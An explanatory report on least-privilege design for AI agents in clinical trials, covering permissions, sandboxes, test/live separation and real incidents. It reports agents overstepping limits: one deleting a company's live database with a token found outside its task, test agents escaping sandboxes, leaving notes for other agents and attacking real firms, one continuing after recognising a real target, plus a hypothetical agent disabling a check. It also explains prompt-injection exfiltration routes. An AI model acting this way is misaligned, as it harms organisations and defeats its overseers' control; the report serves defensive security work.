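# Least-privilege design for AI agents in regulated settings: test environments, live systems and patient data

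## What least privilege means for an AI agent

Least privilege is a computer security rule from the 1970s that a program or user should get only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Engineers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools. In hospitals and clinical trials, where a wrong action can harm a patient or spoil a study's data, this often means that the agent works in a copy of the system, sees no patient records, and changes nothing in the live system until a person has reviewed its work.

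Lindus Health, a company that runs clinical trials for life-science firms, uses agents in this way on its Citrus platform. Ece Kavalci of Lindus Health and colleagues presented the approach on 10 July 2025 to regulators, trial sponsors, technology developers and academics at a Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) working group meeting on AI in trial design. CTTI's *Emerging Programs AI Workgroup Meeting #5* (2025) describes how, before a trial starts, the company turns its protocol (the document that sets out whom the trial treats, how and when) into working software with forms, fields and a schedule of visits. Designers first draw the study on Miro, an online whiteboard. Conventional code, which always gives the same output for the same input, converts the standard parts into configuration files, and AI agents handle the free text. For example, a designer might type that a form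 should appear only if the participant answered yes to an earlier question, and an agent translates that sentence into the platform's own logic.

Lindus Health restricts these agents to environments for user acceptance testing (UAT), the last test before release, in which the intended users check that the system does what they asked for. The agents do not touch the live system, called production, that real patients and staff depend on. They can access only configuration metadata, which describes a system's setup (forms, fields, visit schedules, display rules). They have no access to patient data, which US health privacy law calls protected health information (PHI). The platform logs each prompt, function call and output value with a timestamp, and a person must review whatever an agent has configured before anyone deploys it.

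The design is careful on paper, but CTTI's summary includes no error rate for the agents' translations, no count of the mistakes that reviewers caught or missed, and no account of anyone trying to break the limits. CTTI also doesn't explain what keeps the agents inside UAT. It could be a network with no route to the live system, or just a sentence in the agents' instructions, which would be a much weaker control. CTTI does report that slight changes in how a designer phrases a rule can lead the agents to interpret it differently, and gives this as a reason for manual review. Three months earlier, while announcing a research grant for AI with mathematically proven safeguards, Lindus Health (2025) had itself written that today's AI systems lack the reliability that clinical trial design needs. The company had an interest in stressing the gap that its grant was meant to close, but the phrasing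 problem also suggests that reliability is lacking.

### Tool calls, permissions and credentials

A language model by itself only produces text, so engineers run it inside a host program that lets it act through tool calls. In a tool call, as described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the host shows the model a set of tool definitions, the model emits a structured request, the host executes it, and the result comes back as text that may influence the next request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that makes such calls in a loop on a person's behalf. For example, if a user asks for a text file summarizing what recent emails contain about an event, the model calls one tool to search the mailbox, another to retrieve messages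 and a third to write the file, even though the user didn't name any of these tools.

The host opens the mailbox for the model, so the action passes through ordinary software where engineers can add a policy check. This check is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action the agent attempts. Surapani and colleagues want it to cover reads as well as writes. That seems right for patient data, since an agent that has read a record already holds its contents. How well a check works depends on the agent's tools. A request to update a named display rule is easy to judge, but a mouse click at certain screen coordinates is hard to judge, a problem Christodorescu and colleagues raise about agents that drive a web browser.

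A permission, or privilege, is something a system lets an agent do, such as read a table, call a tool or delete a file. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines it more strictly as an operation paired with the resource it acts on. The stricter definition is useful because "read" does not count as a permission until someone has written down what the agent may read. A credential, often called a token, is a secret that proves identity to a system and carries permissions with it. Its scope is the stated limit on those permissions (which data, which actions, which environment, for how long). A valid token proves the agent's identity, but the agent may still lack authority for the particular action it is attempting.

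Parkinson and colleagues work through an example from GitHub, where programmers store code in project folders called repositories. A user connects a coding assistant with an older, broad type of token, which gives it access to every repository the user can reach and about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools. The rest of the access is unnecessary and can be exploited. In one demonstration, a malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions placed in text it reads. A token limited to reading that one repository would have protected the private code, even though the model would have been just as easy to fool.

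### The principle of 1975

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave least privilege its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their definition is still in use; Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) presented it to students on a computer security course.

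The first reason they gave for least privilege was that it limits the damage an error can do. It also reduces interactions among powerful programs, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. These benefits apply even when there is no attacker. For an agent that configures trials, error looks like a more pressing worry than attack, since CTTI's summary records a weakness in interpreting rules and no attack. A credential that cannot open the live database protects it from both an agent that makes a mistake and one that has been hijacked, so whoever issues the credential does not have to predict which will happen.

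A related principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper is that designers should start from no access and list what they permit, instead of starting from full access and listing what they forbid. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which a user soon reports, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something that should be blocked, which nobody notices in normal use. An agent given only a few chosen tools is therefore a better starting point than one given every tool except the dangerous ones.

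Organisations have found the rule easier to endorse than to follow. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. (A vendor of such analyses has something to sell, but the direction is hardly surprising. Nobody gets a complaint about access that someone has and doesn't need.)

Least privilege also cannot stop an agent from doing its permitted job badly. An agent that writes display rules must have permission to write them, and it can use that permission to write a wrong one. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a related gap: an agent may have no access to sensitive data yet have the power to approve or enable someone else's access, and reviewing its permissions one at a time may not reveal this. The Citrus agents are in a comparable position. They cannot see patient data, but once a person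 releases their work, their rules determine which forms appear in a running trial, and therefore what staff record. The Citrus design uses human review to address this risk, which access restrictions cannot remove.

### Sandboxes, test environments and metadata

People in this field use the word "sandbox" loosely, which makes it easy to miss real differences in protection. CTTI uses it to mean test environments, and recommends "sandbox environments" where developers can test AI tools without risk to live data. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) call their proposal AgentSandbox, and much of what it does is filter the personal information that reaches a short-lived agent created for a single task.

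In the strict sense, a sandbox is a technical enclosure that limits which files, programs and network addresses running code can reach. Android, for example, sandboxes each app by giving it its own part of the file system and no access to the rest. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend the same kind of enclosure for Devin, a coding agent that an injected instruction had caused to send secrets to an outside server. A suitable sandbox would have blocked the tool Devin used from connecting to that server.

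A test environment is a separate copy of a system where people can try changes without affecting the live one. Examples include staging, where engineers rehearse a release, and user acceptance testing (UAT) environments. An agent working in a test environment ordinarily changes only that copy, but it may still have access to other systems and data.

A metadata-only rule limits data. It applies wherever the agent runs, and it has no bearing on what the agent may change.

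Any of these limits can be in place without the others. Code in a sandbox can delete live records if the sandbox allows a connection to the live database and the code holds a credential for it. A UAT environment contains real patient data if someone filled it from a backup of the live system. An agent that can see only metadata can still ruin a trial in progress if it edits the live metadata. Anyone told that an agent is "in a sandbox" therefore needs to find out which of these limits the speaker means.

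User acceptance testing (UAT) environments deserve particular suspicion because they weren't designed to confine an agent. They exist so that, say, a trial nurse can click through a new form and check that it behaves as the team wanted. Their builders care whether the copy is faithful, and have had little reason to ask whether a tester might try to get out, since a nurse with a checklist doesn't look for stray passwords in the settings files. An agent with a general-purpose tool might, through a mistake or because of something it read. Whether the environment can confine an agent depends on the network routes and credentials its builders left inside, which an auditor can't learn from the label "UAT".

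### Limits and instructions

Lindus Health could keep an agent out of the live system by giving it a credential that opens only UAT. It could also tell the agent, in the prompt for each task, to work only in UAT. Both arrangements might be described as "restricted to UAT". In the first, an attempt to reach the live system fails, whatever the model was trying to do. In the second, if the credential opens both systems, the agent has permission to enter the live system, and Lindus Health is relying on the model to follow the instruction.

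Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and that the probability changes with the input and context. In their example, a gatekeeper correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. That might be tolerable if errors were random, but an attacker can keep rewording the request until one version gets through. Even without an attacker, agents may use more powerful tools than they need, as 6 of 11 did in over 30% of cases in a test that Parkinson and colleagues cite. An instruction is still worth writing because it makes bad attempts rarer, but an action that only an instruction forbids should not be listed as something the agent cannot do.

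Software enforces a limit exactly as its author wrote it, even when the author chose the wrong rule. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. Its developers had let `ping` run without approval, presumably because it does little except test whether another computer answers. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and then `ping` an address with the keys embedded in its name. The routine network lookup for that address sent the keys to the attacker.

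### Needs that nobody can list in advance

Writing the right rule requires knowing what the program will need, which is hard to predict for an agent. Agents are usually compared with phone apps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how an app's developer builds it for a fixed set of purposes and declares its permissions in advance, and the user then grants or denies them. An analyst can also read the code to check whether a flashlight app needs the address book. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed program to read. The model works out the steps as it goes, from a sentence written by a user who may know nothing about security.

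Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting service, to say that the work is done. Once the request exists, the minimum permissions are easy to state. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write. But it may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue, which it would be sensible to read but which the earlier rule forbids. Somebody or something must now change the permissions, when the agent's context already includes text written by strangers. Clearing the context first would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned. A legitimate change of plan and a prompt injection can look much alike here, because in both the agent reads something new and adjusts what it does.

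Official bodies are working on the problem but have not solved it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a scope that adjusts as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase. This describes the goal adequately but does not explain how to determine the scope.

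It is difficult to predict from a task's description which permissions an agent will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small model to choose which of 15 permissions a task required, then tested it on 100 unfamiliar tasks from an invented company. The model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, the figures were 11% and 42%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use, which was to withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met it at any setting. These were one researcher's synthetic office tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to a hospital. However, settings that withheld fewer necessary permissions generally granted more unnecessary ones, and that trade-off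 probably applies in hospitals too.

This problem is easier for Citrus than for a general office assistant. Citrus's agents do a narrow job, translating rules into one platform's logic, and trial sponsors at the CTTI meeting were especially interested in configurations that repeat from one trial to the next. For work like that, a person can list most of what the agent will need in advance.

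## Listing what the agent needs and what each permission could harm

Someone who knows the work splits the task into steps. For each step, they list the resource the agent must reach, the action it takes, the range of records, how long it needs access, and the worst result if it misused that access. Then they remove every permission that no step needs. The range and duration are easy to leave vague. For example, "reads study configuration" could mean access to one study for an afternoon or indefinite access to every study the company runs.

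Suppose a designer on a platform like Citrus types a rule for when a pregnancy-test form should appear. The agent reads that sentence and the names of the study's forms and fields. It looks up the platform's syntax for such rules, writes the rule in the UAT environment, and marks it ready for a reviewer. None of these steps involves a patient record, the live system or an email.

A rough scale is enough to rate the worst result of each permission. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) rates a tool by whether anyone can undo its effect, whether outsiders would see it, and whether it moves anything of value. Searching is low risk, editing a calendar entry is medium, and sending, deleting or paying is high. Where the two annotators disagreed, the paper used the higher rating, because rating a tool too high only adds an authorisation step, while rating it too low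 can expose a dangerous tool. The scale puts read-only tools in the lowest tier, which would be a mistake in a hospital, where reading a record can be harmful in itself. Stanford's guidance on AI agents, *Know Your Risks*, tells teams to classify each use by the sensitivity of the data as well as by the action, which suits patient data better.

Deciding which permissions to strike out also requires a test, since almost any permission can look useful to somebody. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent new abilities. The researchers remove an action and run the task again. If the essential steps still happen and the user still gets what they asked for, the action was unnecessary. They also count an action as excessive if the user's request never authorised it. One skill they examined,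 "deep-work", records sessions of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill's instructions also have the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect network settings and command history, none of which is needed to produce the chart.

Listing permissions by task as well as by job title can remove much more of the exposure, as Noyan's experiment with an invented company suggests. Noyan started with agents that held all 15 permissions and measured exposure by counting the most dangerous permissions three times as heavily as the mildest. Limits by department removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding limits by task raised this to 84.4%. The second figure overstates the benefit because it also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake.

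### Five places to narrow a permission

Crossing out a whole tool is only the bluntest way to reduce access. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a designer can narrow it:

- the tools that the model can see
- the single call, meaning whether the current step needs the tool at all
- the arguments of the call, such as which form, which study or which recipient
- the data that the tool returns to the model
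- the authority that the agent passes on to sub-agents, which are further agents it sets to work on part of the task

Hiding tools that an agent doesn't need is easy and gives considerable protection. An agent that summarises an email has no use for tools that send, forward or delete. If it can see them while it reads a stranger's message, the only safeguard against an injected instruction to send mail is the model's refusal to follow it. Iyer and Babu hid risky tools until a trusted step had confirmed, for instance, that the recipient was genuine. In their own benchmark, with seven models, this eliminated the risky calls that injected instructions aimed for. The design nearly guarantees that result, since the host refuses any call to a tool it has not shown. The protection broke down when injected text could forge the confirmation.

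Hiding tools does not stop the agent from passing a bad argument to a tool it is allowed to use. This is the main danger for the configuration agent, because it needs the tool that writes display rules and could use it on the wrong form. Its designers should therefore put most of their effort into restricting the arguments. The host can refuse any call that names a form other than the one in the request.

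The last level matters for Citrus because, according to CTTI, the platform divides its work among modular agents that consult documentation, format output or call functions. An output formatter probably needs no tools, and a documentation reader doesn't need write access. If they all share one credential, though, the division organizes the software but doesn't limit what a module can do after receiving misleading input.

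### The configuration agent's list

CTTI does not list the tools in Citrus, so the table below uses invented ones that a developer might connect on the first day. The task is the pregnancy-test rule.

| Tool | Access on the first day | Access the task needs | Worst result of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read configuration | All studies, test and live | Form and field names of one study, in UAT | A competitor learns an unpublished trial design |
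| Search documentation | The whole company wiki | The platform's pages on display rules | Planted text on a page misleads the agent |
| Write display rule | Any form in any study | The form named in the request, in UAT | Staff never see a form they should fill in |
| Query database | Any query on the UAT database | None | Patient records leak, if someone filled UAT from a live backup |
| Deploy build | UAT and live | None; a person deploys after review | A wrong rule reaches a running trial |
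| Send email | Any address | None; the reviewer sees the result in the platform | Study documents or passwords leave the company |

The agent loses three of its six tools and keeps narrower versions of the other three. Its remaining access should expire when it hands the rule to the reviewer. Developers may miss the database tool most, because a single free-form query can answer almost any question about a study. That flexibility also makes it hard to say in advance which queries are safe, so the agent is better off with a tool that returns only form and field names.

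Checking the table one row at a time can miss harm that comes from combining permissions. An agent that can both read a confidential document and send email can leak the document, even though either permission alone may be fine. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule that no agent should combine three things in one session: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. In their design, each of these stays on the session's record after the permission expires, because the agent still holds what it read. The configuration agent already has two of the three, since it reads text that other people typed and can change the study. Metadata-only access keeps it from having the third, sensitive data, but the database tool would have removed that protection if UAT contained real records.

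Permissions can also combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* treats one agent as able to influence another whenever it can write to something the other reads. So for each write permission, the inventory should also name who or what reads the result.

### Which limit stops which harm

Citrus has three broad limits: the agents work only in UAT, they see only metadata, and a person reviews their work. How much these help depends on what goes wrong. An agent can make a mistake, follow an injected instruction, or exceed its remit by doing something nobody wanted to advance its assigned task. Someone can also steal its credential. The table takes one concrete example of each and assumes that the limits hold, which software outside the model must ensure.

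| What goes wrong | Test environment only | Metadata only | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the agent writes a rule that hides a form staff need | Reduces the harm: the error stays in UAT until release | Does nothing | Reduces the harm: reviewers catch some errors |
| Prompt injection: planted text tells the agent to send patient records out | Reduces the harm: live records are out of reach, but UAT may contain copies | Stops it: the agent has no records to send | Does nothing: the records leave before the review |
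| Stolen credential: a thief uses the agent's token to edit a running trial | Stops it: the token opens only UAT | Does nothing: a live trial's settings are metadata | Does nothing: the thief skips the review |
| Goal past its remit: told to make a build pass its checks, the agent switches off a check | Reduces the harm: the change stays in UAT until release | Does nothing: the checks are metadata too | Reduces the harm, if the reviewer looks at the checks |

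Metadata-only access protects confidentiality but does not ensure that what the agent builds is correct. It may even make some errors harder to find, because the agent cannot test its rules on the unusual answers that real participants give.

Whether a safeguard works can depend on the event. If an attacker plants text to get a false display rule instead of patient records, metadata-only access does not help, but the reviewer might catch the rule. If the thief wants to copy trial designs, a token for UAT may be all they need. An organisation should therefore fill in this table with the worst results from its own inventory, rather than state only that it has "protected against prompt injection".

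The harm a stolen credential could do also depends on where access is limited. One way to give an agent only metadata is to let its tool read everything and remove patient details before the model sees the result. But the tool's credential can still open the records, so a thief who uses it directly gets all of them. If the credential itself cannot read patient records, neither the agent nor a thief can use it to reach them.

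An agent may exceed its remit while using only permissions that it properly holds. Surapani and colleagues discuss reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measured objective while defeating the intended one, and observe that no credential check detects it. In the example above, the remedy is to notice, while drawing up the list, that the agent can edit the checks on its own work, and to remove that permission. A narrower write tool would then provide the "stops" entry that the table lacks for this event.

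### The confused deputy

Someone with few permissions can sometimes get a program with many permissions to act for them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. It has authority from several sources and no way to determine which applies to a given request.

Surapani and colleagues describe how this could happen with agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The sub-agent holds a valid payment credential, so it pays. The payment service can verify the credential but cannot detect that a stranger's email triggered the payment.

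It can also happen without an attacker. Suppose a junior trial designer is allowed to comment on the whiteboard but not to change the visit schedule. They write "move the week 4 visit to week 6" in a comment, and an agent with permission to edit schedules makes the change. The designer has used the agent's permission to do something they aren't allowed to do, possibly without realising it, and the log shows a change by the agent.

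As with the GitHub token, narrow permissions help even when the model is fooled. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a calendar assistant reads an invitation containing a request for the user's salary details. A policy check can block the salary lookup without detecting that the invitation is malicious, because the user gave the assistant permission only to read that week's calendar.

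Many tools now available to agents make the problem worse. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A separate program, the MCP server, holds the credentials and carries out each request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 of these servers and found insecure authorisation in 2,846 (46.4%). Some never checked whether a caller was authorised, while others checked once and reused the approval for the next caller. This matters most where several agents or outside programs can reach the same server, and less where only one caller can. In a smaller review of 87 popular open-source projects, the same team found 8 with flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

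The inventory therefore also needs to state, for each permission, on whose behalf the agent may use it. A sensible rule is that the agent takes an action for a person only if both the agent and that person are allowed to take it. Under this rule, the agent in the whiteboard example would have refused to move the visit. The rule is hard to apply because each request has to carry the person's identity to the system that acts on it. Surapani and colleagues examined two set-ups that organisations can deploy today, one built on MCP and the other on Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. The credential does not identify the human behind the request in either set-up.

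### How permissions pile up

An inventory can go out of date as the agent changes. A new feature may come with a new permission, which usually stays after the feature is removed. Each addition may be reasonable by itself, so there is never an obvious moment to object. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists this accumulation, which engineers call permission creep, as a common form of excessive access.

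An agent can also gain capabilities without anyone changing its code. An agent approved to read calendars can send messages if an administrator adds an email tool to the server it already uses. Surapani and colleagues want a new approval whenever a tool is added or its description changes. Stanford requires staff to update an agent's risk classification as its capabilities change, and to review high-risk systems every year. Scheduled reviews are useful because people may become less cautious and grant more access to an agent that makes few visible mistakes. In the user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes.

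Independent figures on excess access exist, but they measure different things. Wu and colleagues found that 6,590 of the 68,312 skills they analysed (just under 10%) took excessive actions. Their detector did well but made some errors on 200 hand-labelled skills, so the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. These workflows are automated scripts, not AI agents, and the study appears to count access that a script held, whether or not it used it. Neither figure comes from hospitals or clinical trials. Surveys by security vendors fill some of the gaps, but Surapani and colleagues treat them as indicative only, because of possible selection bias and commercial interest.

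An organisation can get a better figure from its own logs by comparing the permissions it granted with those the agent used. Suppose the configuration agent began with five permitted actions and has nine a year later, each of which applies to all 40 of the company's studies. A permission is an action on a particular resource, so the agent holds 9 × 40 = 360 permissions. If it used five of the actions on each of three studies in the last 90 days, it used 15 permissions, or about 4%. Counting only the names of the actions would give 5 of 9, or 56%, which understates how much access went unused.

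The reviewer then looks at the four unused actions. Two belonged to a data migration that finished months ago, and one reads a form library that the company has retired, so the reviewer removes all three. The fourth restores an earlier version of a build. It went unused because no build failed, but it will be needed eventually, so the reviewer replaces the agent's standing access with access on request. The reviewer also restricts the five remaining actions to the three active studies. These changes cut the agent's standing permissions from 360 to 15 without affecting its current work.

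The review period should cover at least one complete trial set-up, because an agent that sets up trials works in bursts, and nearly all its permissions would look idle in a quarter with no new trial. Nor does the agent necessarily need every permission it uses. It may call a broad tool because the tool is there, or because an injected instruction told it to. Parkinson and colleagues propose using the log to flag idle permissions for removal and repeatedly requested ones for possible addition, with the agent's owner deciding each case. They regard frequent use as evidence that the work requires a permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

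## Separating the test environment from the live system

Separating the test environment from the live system removes access that nobody meant to give and that is therefore not in the inventory, such as a disk that both happen to share. Nothing an agent does in test can then change the live system.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database while working on a task in staging. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

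The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work when it came across a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a cloud disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

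The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live data and its backups, which Railway stored on the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

PocketOS had given the agent written rules, and the tool's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its action is weak evidence of what caused it, though the mistake is plausible. Neither Crane nor Railway specifies whether staging and the live system shared the volume or the agent picked the wrong one.

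Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a token with less access. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit a token by action, environment or resource, so every token gives full access. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a customer can restrict a project token to a single environment. The token on PocketOS's disk covered the whole account. Railway presumably knows which tokens it issues, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

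The reply also doesn't resolve Crane's complaint about actions. The three types of token differ in where they work, not in what they can do there. Railway has a fourth method with finer permissions, but designed it for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. Restricting the token to staging would have prevented the deletion. But a token for managing the live site's domains has to work in the live environment, and based on Railway's description, it might still have been able to delete a live volume. It would have been safer to keep that token off any disk the staging agent could read.

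More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. Railway keeps its own off-site copies in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. So a good copy probably existed throughout, but PocketOS didn't know that and spent the weekend running on data from January.

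Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted immediately. The safeguard therefore didn't cover the route an agent was likely to take, and other platforms may well have the same gap. Railway has since added the delay to the API and extended it to backups. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but if an agent deleted a trial database on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would end on Sunday, before most trial staff would next open it.

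ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* quotes Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, who called the incident an access control failure. His company sells access control, but the facts support him. Although the agent behaved badly, it could not have deleted the live data without the token.

### What has to be separate

Test and live environments often share six things, any of which can give an agent a way across.

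| What to separate | How to separate it | Sign that test and live share it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Test users and applications belong to their own cloud account and hold no rights in the live one | A test user or application appears in the live system's list of permissions |
| Credentials | Each environment has its own passwords and tokens, and the agent cannot read the live ones | A token found in test also opens the live system |
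| Network routes | The test network has no path to live servers | A live server answers a connection from test |
| Storage | Each environment has its own databases, disks and file stores | The same disk or database identifier appears in both sets of settings |
| Backups | Copies of live data sit in another account, under a credential used for nothing else | Whoever can delete the data can delete its backups |
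| Outgoing channels | Test uses a dummy mail server and simulated versions of outside systems | A real person receives a test message, or a laboratory logs a test order |

Access shared between test and live systems also led to a breach at Microsoft, with no AI involved. In its first disclosure, Microsoft (2024) reported that Russian state hackers broke into an old account in late November 2023 and copied emails from senior leaders and from legal and cybersecurity staff. The account was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that served no live purpose. Microsoft's security team detected the attack on 12 January 2024. In guidance for security teams two weeks later, Microsoft (2024) explained that an old test application had elevated rights in the company's corporate environment, which the hackers used to grant themselves access to email. The application gave them a way from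 the test environment into a live system, as the token on PocketOS's disk did for the agent.

The log review in the previous section would not have found that application, because it starts from the rights an agent is known to hold and use. A forgotten test application is not in anyone's inventory. The search has to start from the live system, by listing every person and program with rights in it and checking which environment each one belongs to. Microsoft advises looking most closely at privileges attached to identities that are unknown or no longer in use.

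On a properly separated network, the configuration agent's attempts to open the live database never reach it. If an attempt returns "wrong password", the agent has a route to the database and only the password keeps it from the records, even though the refused login can look like a successful block.

Network rules cannot separate the test environment from the live system for some services. A cloud provider's management interface often has one address for all of a customer's environments, as Railway's API apparently does, so a rule that lets the agent manage staging also lets it reach the live system. Only the limits on the agent's credential can then keep it from changing the live system, which makes a broad token more dangerous.

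Backups need a stricter rule than other storage. Separate disks protect the live data from a mistake in test, but backups also have to survive a mistake in the live system. An administrator who can delete the live database in the course of ordinary work should therefore need a different credential, ideally one that a different person holds, to delete its copies. (The next section deals with live backups that people load into test databases.)

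Outgoing channels are the easiest to overlook, because the agent may have no permission to use them. The configuration agent lost its email tool when its designers drew up the inventory, but a trial platform itself sends visit reminders to participants, orders to laboratories and shipping requests for the study drug. If the builders of the UAT environment copied its settings from the live system, they also copied the addresses of the live email, laboratory and shipping services. If the agent then writes a rule that makes a form appear, a tester who completes the form might trigger a real shipment. Messages to invented participants can also reach a real company if their email addresses use its domain.

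Separation means paying for and maintaining a second set of systems, which gradually diverge from the live ones. A simulated laboratory may accept an order that the real one would reject, so the error first appears after release. Shared services are also convenient, such as a single service that supplies developers across the company with software packages from the internet. The alternative is to copy approved packages into the test environment in advance, but somebody then has to keep that collection up to date.

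### Tests and training runs that reached real organisations

AI developers also run agents in environments they believe are closed, and in 2026 several of these turned out to be open. In most of these cases, the agents had been told to practise hacking, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so the cases are poor evidence of how often an agent that writes display rules would try to leave UAT. They are more useful for understanding how specialists came to misjudge a boundary they relied on.

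In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. They were looking for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages. The packages came through a shared service that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to get out of the test environment.

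OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, added that the trouble had begun in training runs two months before the incident. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in the package service, although OpenAI meant these agents to work alone. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed signs of both events in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know what the team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's technical report as a record of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

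On 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked out the package service, which drew attention to it. OpenAI's security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The agents regained internet access through it on 8 July, the day OpenAI says the rebuild was completed. The repair had removed particular flaws, but untrusted agents could still use a machine that was connected to the internet.

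The agents then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI has since reported that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the company's public product. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but the company is assessing its own product, and a hundredth of a large number of attempts may still be too many. OpenAI also says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. It now wants its controls to ensure that a break-in at one workload or supporting service is not enough to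 give access to the internet or another internal network. A hospital can apply the same standard to its own shared services.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model might have had internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models had broken into three real organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environment first, because the machines had an open internet connection. Anthropic had built the tests with an outside company, Irregular, and believed the machines were offline. It attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

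Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it then stole and used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it identified the target as real.

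Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was worse than no instruction, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the internet wasn't real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. That may be so, but Opus 4.7's behaviour is a reason not to depend on such a prompt.

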